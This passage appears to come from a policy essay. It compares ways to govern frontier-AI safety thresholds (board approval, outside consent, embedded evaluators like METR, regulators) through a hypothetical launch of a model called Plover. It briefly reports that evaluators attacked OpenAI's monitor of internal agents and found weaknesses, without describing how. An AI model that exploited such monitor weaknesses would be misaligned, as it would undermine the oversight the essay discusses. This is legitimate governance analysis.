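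The next reviews were no faster. Anthropic published its August Risk Report on the 14th. According to its list of publications, METR published its review of the section on misaligned models on 20 October, 67 days later, and its review of the section on automated research on 5 November, 83 days after the report. Norholm could have launched Plover and finished the late monitor in those 83 days.

Anthropic also had wide control over what METR could print in November. According to uncutnews' *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of the report, the company could redact anything that was not already public. METR could disclose that it had done so and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. METR also published a table of important evidence that it could and could not discuss, so readers could at least see where the gaps were.

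Anthropic may have had good reasons to redact, but it decides how much those reasons justify redacting, even though its own conduct is under review. A second outsider, employed by neither side, could settle disputes over redactions without publishing the details.

### Evaluators with desks inside the company

On 12 September 2026 Amodei promised closer scrutiny. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, each frontier company would give a permanent team of outside evaluators access much like an employee's. The team would check that the company followed its own safety practices and commitments, and would report incidents. This review of adherence would not have to wait until month six.

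Anthropic announced the first team on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported that Anthropic gave six METR staff company computers, office space and internal tools similar to those its own risk assessors use. Employees may speak to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk. The team may not access customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture.

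The terms on publication are better than those for the November review, which began earlier under a separate arrangement. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes the company as saying it cannot veto what METR publishes, though it can require redactions in narrow, predefined categories. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Anthropic also has two lower tiers of evaluator. Evaluators in the middle tier can publish without permission but do not get an employee's access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, still needs the company's approval to publish. In October METR was the only organisation in the top tier, and Anthropic was in early talks with others.

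In Plover's case, an embedded evaluator could learn on day 1 that the model had crossed the threshold, and on day 3 that the executives were rewriting the rule. She could tell the directors about the range of 0.4 to 4 before they voted. She could also warn the public before day 15, if she could write the warning in time. But she could not stop the launch, and because the arrangement is voluntary, Norholm could end it.

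Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside the largest banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that large banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of practice, while six people would spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents. Krell works for a company that sells security services, but his point about numbers is sound. Bank examiners also have legal authority. The best reply is that six people can follow a few decisions closely, and a crossed threshold two weeks before a launch date would be an obvious one to choose.

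By December the promise looked somewhat weaker. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz praises Anthropic, and OpenAI after it, for committing to embedded evaluators, but judges that the commitment "has not entirely survived contact with reality". He says the companies are letting evaluators in but not showing them everything an employee would see, because they want to protect their intellectual property. The work METR lists at OpenAI is more limited. One METR staff member and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents and found several new weaknesses.

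### Somebody else writes the threshold

Norholm's executives could not amend a threshold that belonged to a standards body or a regulator. Suppose a federal agency has imposed the rule about steps on every developer. Norholm sends the agency its test results on day 1, and on day 3 asks it to change "any step" to "the hardest step". New federal rules usually take many months, so unless the agency grants an exemption, Norholm waits for Plover's monitor and launches Plover on day 57.

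The agency might be able to judge better than Norholm whether the threshold is badly drawn, because it would see every developer's results. If five companies' models all helped with cultures and none helped with the hardest step, that would be much better evidence than one trial with 40 volunteers. The agency would know less about Plover, though, and would depend on Norholm or an outside tester for that information.

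Anthropic says in its own policy that the best long-term arrangement is probably one in which third parties decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and which of those arguments are adequate. Several proposals from 2026 would move American law in that direction, but they differ on who would have the power to stop a model.

The Frontier Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would have a new official in the Commerce Department license independent organisations to assess developers. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's development work if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). A monitor that is six weeks late would hardly justify using this emergency power.

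Anthropic circulated a draft bill to a few congressional offices. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes the company's head of federal affairs, who said the bill aimed to let the Commerce Department ask a federal court to block a model with dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards, supported by an independent evaluator's assessment. This divides the work more thoroughly than the Frontier Act does, because the evaluator supplies the facts, the department brings the case and a judge decides it. This process would also be slower, and Mowshowitz objects that the draft would have overridden state laws without a strong enough federal standard in return.

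Amodei went further on 30 November. He wants regulators to have the power to block models, and he wants the law to require risk assessments before training starts and embedded evaluators at every frontier company. He also proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days before anyone uses a much more capable new model in research to improve later models. A fixed number of days leaves less room for interpretation than a requirement for "sufficient" safeguards. But someone must still decide which models are much more capable, and if the developer decides, it can still interpret the rule for itself.

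Critics attack such plans from both sides. Representative Greg Casar wants a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control, and Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that safety experts think Amodei's version would not stop the most dangerous advances. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, favour setting thresholds for automated research in advance, but warn against creating a regulatory apparatus that a small group of companies could use to concentrate power. Such capture is plausible because the developers employ most of the people who understand the tests, and a threshold that suits the largest developer might keep out a smaller rival.

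A regulator would also hold both powers, since it would write rules and judge cases under them. But its officials would not profit from Plover's launch, and a court could check their reading of the rule. The regulator's slowness would be less of a problem if the official threshold were only a minimum. Norholm could then adopt stricter rules immediately, and would need the agency's approval only to go below the minimum.

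### The designs side by side

Norholm could combine several of these designs. For example, a compliance officer closes the loopholes that a rule about loosening leaves open. The table shows each design separately and assumes that anyone inside Norholm or on the trust who must approve a change does so as fast as the design allows, and that no regulator grants an exemption.

| Design | Independence from the launch | Information | Earliest launch without a waiver | Exits closed |
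|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board approves the executives' drafts | Moderate; directors answer to shareholders | Mostly from the executives | Day 15 | Amendment, if the board really examines drafts |
| Separate officers for text and compliance | Moderate; depends on who can dismiss the compliance officer | Good; results come straight from the testers | Day 15, after an open amendment | Interpretation and waiver |
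| Outside consent for loosening | High, if executives do not choose the trust's members | Weak, unless the trust insists on the full report | Day 24; stricter rules at once | Amendment that loosens |
| New wording for new models only | Not needed for the current model | Executives know little about how the next model will score | Day 57, unless they reinterpret the rule | Amendment, for the current model |
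| Public log and outside review | High for the reviewer, who cannot stop a launch | Ranges from organisation charts to full technical access | Day 15 | None, but all three become easier to see |
| Standards body or regulator sets thresholds | High, with some risk of capture | Broad across companies, thinner on each model | Day 57 | Amendment; also interpretation and waiver, if the outside body controls them |
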